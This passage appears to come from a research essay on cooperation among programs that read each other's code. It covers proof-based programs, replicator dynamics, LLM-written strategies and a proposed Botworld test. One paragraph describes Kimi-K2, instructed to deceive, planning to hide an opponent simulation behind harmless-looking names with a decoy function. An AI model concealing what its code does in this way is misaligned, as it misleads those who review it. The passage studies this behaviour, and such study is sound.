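Programs that search for proofs about each other are too slow to run in large numbers, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out by proof what each pair would do and then simulated only the growth of the population. They used the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which a program's share grows if it earns more than the population's average. (It has nothing to do with Core War's replicators.)

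With full transparency, the populations of eight programs all reached full cooperation, but the surviving programs differed. In some populations, only the cautious proof-based program survived. In most, it survived alongside an unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot, which treats each opponent as that opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. All three cooperate with each other and earn 2, so the equation gives none of them an advantage.

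The populations differ in how well they would resist a new program. Three of the eight programs can exploit a population of unconditional cooperators. A population of TitForTatBots is vulnerable to a program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators but defects against TitForTatBot. No program in the library does better against the cautious program than the cautious program does against itself. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses the cautious program with a probability of at least 1/9.

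A population that looks stable could therefore drift to a mix in which defectors can spread. Suppose it contains only cautious programs and unconditional cooperators, which all earn 2. A rare defector gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 0 from each cautious program, so it earns more than 2 on average once unconditional cooperators make up more than two-thirds of the population. The simulations had no random drift and no newcomers, so this could not happen in them.

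These programs also read each other for nothing. If a proof search lowers a robot's payoff even slightly, two cautious robots are no longer in equilibrium, because one of them could stay unconditionally and save the price of the search. One might expect peace to collapse, but it can survive in a mixture. In the low-gain cell, let a search take *e* off a robot's payoff, and let there be three kinds of robot:

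- unconditional stayers, which don't search;
- cautious robots, which search once;
- robots running PrudentBot, which search twice, destroy unconditional stayers and stay with the other two kinds. (This assumes that PrudentBot works as intended.)

Stayers do as well as cautious robots if PrudentBots make up *e*/15 of the robots, and PrudentBots do as well as cautious robots if stayers make up *e*/5. If *e* is 0.3, for example, 92% of robots are cautious, 6% are stayers and 2% are PrudentBots, and each kind averages 14.7. A robot that always attacked would average 10.4.

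This mixture is an equilibrium among these programs, but an evolving population wouldn't stay there. Stayers spread among cautious robots because searching lowers a robot's payoff and stayers don't search. PrudentBots spread among stayers by destroying them, and cautious robots spread among PrudentBots because they search only once. The shares move around the equilibrium in loops, which widen because a stayer loses 15 when a PrudentBot destroys it, while the PrudentBot gains only 5. Robots that always attack can also spread if they appear when most of the others are stayers. So even a mostly peaceful population can have a cycle like Core War's.

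### Programs written by language models

People have found it hard to write programs that make good use of an opponent's code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored it and played at random. Glass calls this the only open tournament of its kind, but the Darwin Game was another, and its winner did exploit what it could read.

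Language models might do better, because they can both read and write programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they read programs, using the code for 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognizing familiar labels. Models were less accurate when a strategy involved chance. The task is easier than a robot's in the two-robot cell, because the opponent is fixed and doesn't read anything.

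In the main experiment, two copies of another model, Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's current code and the history of moves. The models played ten matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting ten rounds. After each match, they saw the programs and results and wrote new programs. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

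Each model had one of three instructions: to maximize its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped. In general, all three types scored highest against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it, but only moderately. The deceptive type tried to exploit its opponents most often but did not do much better than they did.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs in the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain score maximizers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. Whether a model survives therefore depends on the game and sometimes the starting mixture, as well as on the model's instructions.

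It is hard to say how much the ability to read code contributed. Programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, because by then the models had seen the earlier programs and could prepare for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models often settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves and can support cooperation without reading code.

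In a separate experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program without seeing the other's. Their instructions were to cooperate with programs similar to their own, with tit for tat suggested as a fallback. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, 85.5% of the 400 moves were cooperative. Only one of the 58 defections came directly after a round in which both programs had cooperated, so the difficulty was in starting or restoring cooperation. Because the models were told to cooperate, this rate doesn't show how often they would do so without those instructions.

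A deceptive program may not match its written plan, so it is worth checking the code itself. For one such program in the Coin Game, Kimi-K2's written plan was to simulate its opponent's next move, hide the simulation behind harmless-looking names and include a decoy function. The finished program has the simulation but not the decoy. It also appears to give the simulated opponent the two coins in the wrong order, so it predicts the moves of an opponent chasing the wrong colour. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify deceptive programs and showed it the plans along with the code, so some of the deception it found may have existed only in the plans.

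In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program as the best reply to another program's code. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. The players had no reason to betray each other, so the results test whether reading code helps players predict each other, not whether it helps them trust each other. Prediction may not be enough to produce cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an experiment by Adrian Hutter (2020) in which agents that learned by trial and error could see each other's strategies and still did not settle on cooperation.

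In 2026, Glass let players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of programs. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all, and this choice may depend on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of the nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, in both roles.

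Players value money less the more they have, so keeping everything instead of sharing raises the dictator's payoff by only 0.68, while receiving a share is worth 3.43. A dictator therefore gains by sharing with up to five players if that persuades one more to share in return. Dictators shared in 55 of the 81 published decisions. In 9 of the 36 pairings between different strategies, one player shared and the other took everything. The leading strategy shared with exactly those who would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, just behind the one that always shared.

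Two of the top three strategies treated players who always share differently. The coalition took from them because they help exploiters survive. Chivalry protected them by treating each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer, which is the rule TitForTatBot follows. The coalition and Chivalry punished each other. When Glass simulated strong selection for high scores from 2,000 random starting populations, the coalition survived and Chivalry almost vanished in about 80% of them, and the reverse happened in the rest.

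The cooperation may be due more to the judge than to the strategies. If both players will share only with someone who would share with them, then mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with the texts, and the judge has to pick one. Claude, the judge, chose sharing. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of its decisions, but they may also lean toward sharing. The rules also banned secret handshakes, so the results provide little evidence about mimics.

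### Designing a test of the two-robot cell

The following table compares these worlds with the two-robot cell.

| World | Who can read | Who can destroy | What a look costs | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core War | Every program | Every program | One turn | Constant attack and a cycle of three types |
| Tierra | Every program | No program | Some processor time | Parasites, resistant hosts and new parasites |
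| The Darwin Game | Every program | No program, though one could sabotage a simulator | Processor time and the risk of sabotage | An alliance of clones, which a mimic outlived |
| Proof-based programs of Duclaux and colleagues | Every program | No program | Nothing | Full cooperation in nearly all populations |
| Kimi-K2's programs | Every program and its author | No program | No points | Moderate exploitation and different survivors in different games |
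| Glass's written strategies | The dictator | No player | Nothing | Sharing in 68% of decisions |
| Two-robot cell in Botworld | A robot that inspects | Every robot | One step | No published run |

The table can't show whether programs fight because they can destroy each other, since Core War also lacks any reward for peace and the cooperative worlds all have one. A test has to change one rule at a time. The low-gain cell offers a suitable series of tests. If neither robot can read the other, both should get 10. If one robot is armed and can read the other without losing points, both should still get 10. If the reader then loses its weapon and each inspection takes 0.1 off its score, the payoffs should rise to about 15, unless the robots are stuck in the equilibrium without trust. Duclaux and colleagues did something similar when they changed only how much programs knew about each other.

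Small differences in payoff take many meetings to detect. In the two-step high-gain case, if the rival attacks 5% of the time, waiting yields 20.9 on average and striking first yields 20. Because a robot that waits gets either 22 or nothing, it takes more than 100 meetings for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the rival attacks 10% of the time, which is close to the threshold, it takes more than 4,000 meetings.

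A population can also keep circling an equilibrium without reaching it. In the game between the watcher and the armed robot, ambushes become common when watchers stop looking. Watchers then look more often, ambushes become rare, and watchers stop looking again. At any one moment, almost all watchers might be inspecting or almost none. Under the replicator equation, the averages over a full cycle match the equilibrium. An experiment that subtracts less from a watcher's payoff for each secret inspection should therefore find fewer ambushes on average but the same average rate of inspection. Comparing two snapshots could easily give the wrong result.

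A population that has stopped changing may only lack a program that could disrupt it. The experimenter should add a few copies of new programs and see whether they spread. In the two-robot cell, these should include robots that always attack, robots that always stay, and mimics that pass the check used by the peaceful majority. Tierra's resistant hosts looked secure until the 51-instruction parasite appeared. The search for new programs also has to be capable of finding strong ones. A single attempt by GPT-4.1 mini beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors, so failing to find an invader that way would have been weak evidence that a population was stable.

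A program can behave as the analysis predicts without anyone having reasoned about it. Ray's parasites arose by mutation and spread because they copied quickly. Comments in the code are also poor evidence of reasoning, since Kumar and colleagues warn that those their model wrote in its warriors may be false. A better test is to change the payoffs without warning. If the value of destroying a peaceful robot falls from 20 to 12 in the low-gain cell, a robot that works out its best reply should stop attacking at once, while one whose program evolved to attack will continue until selection replaces it.
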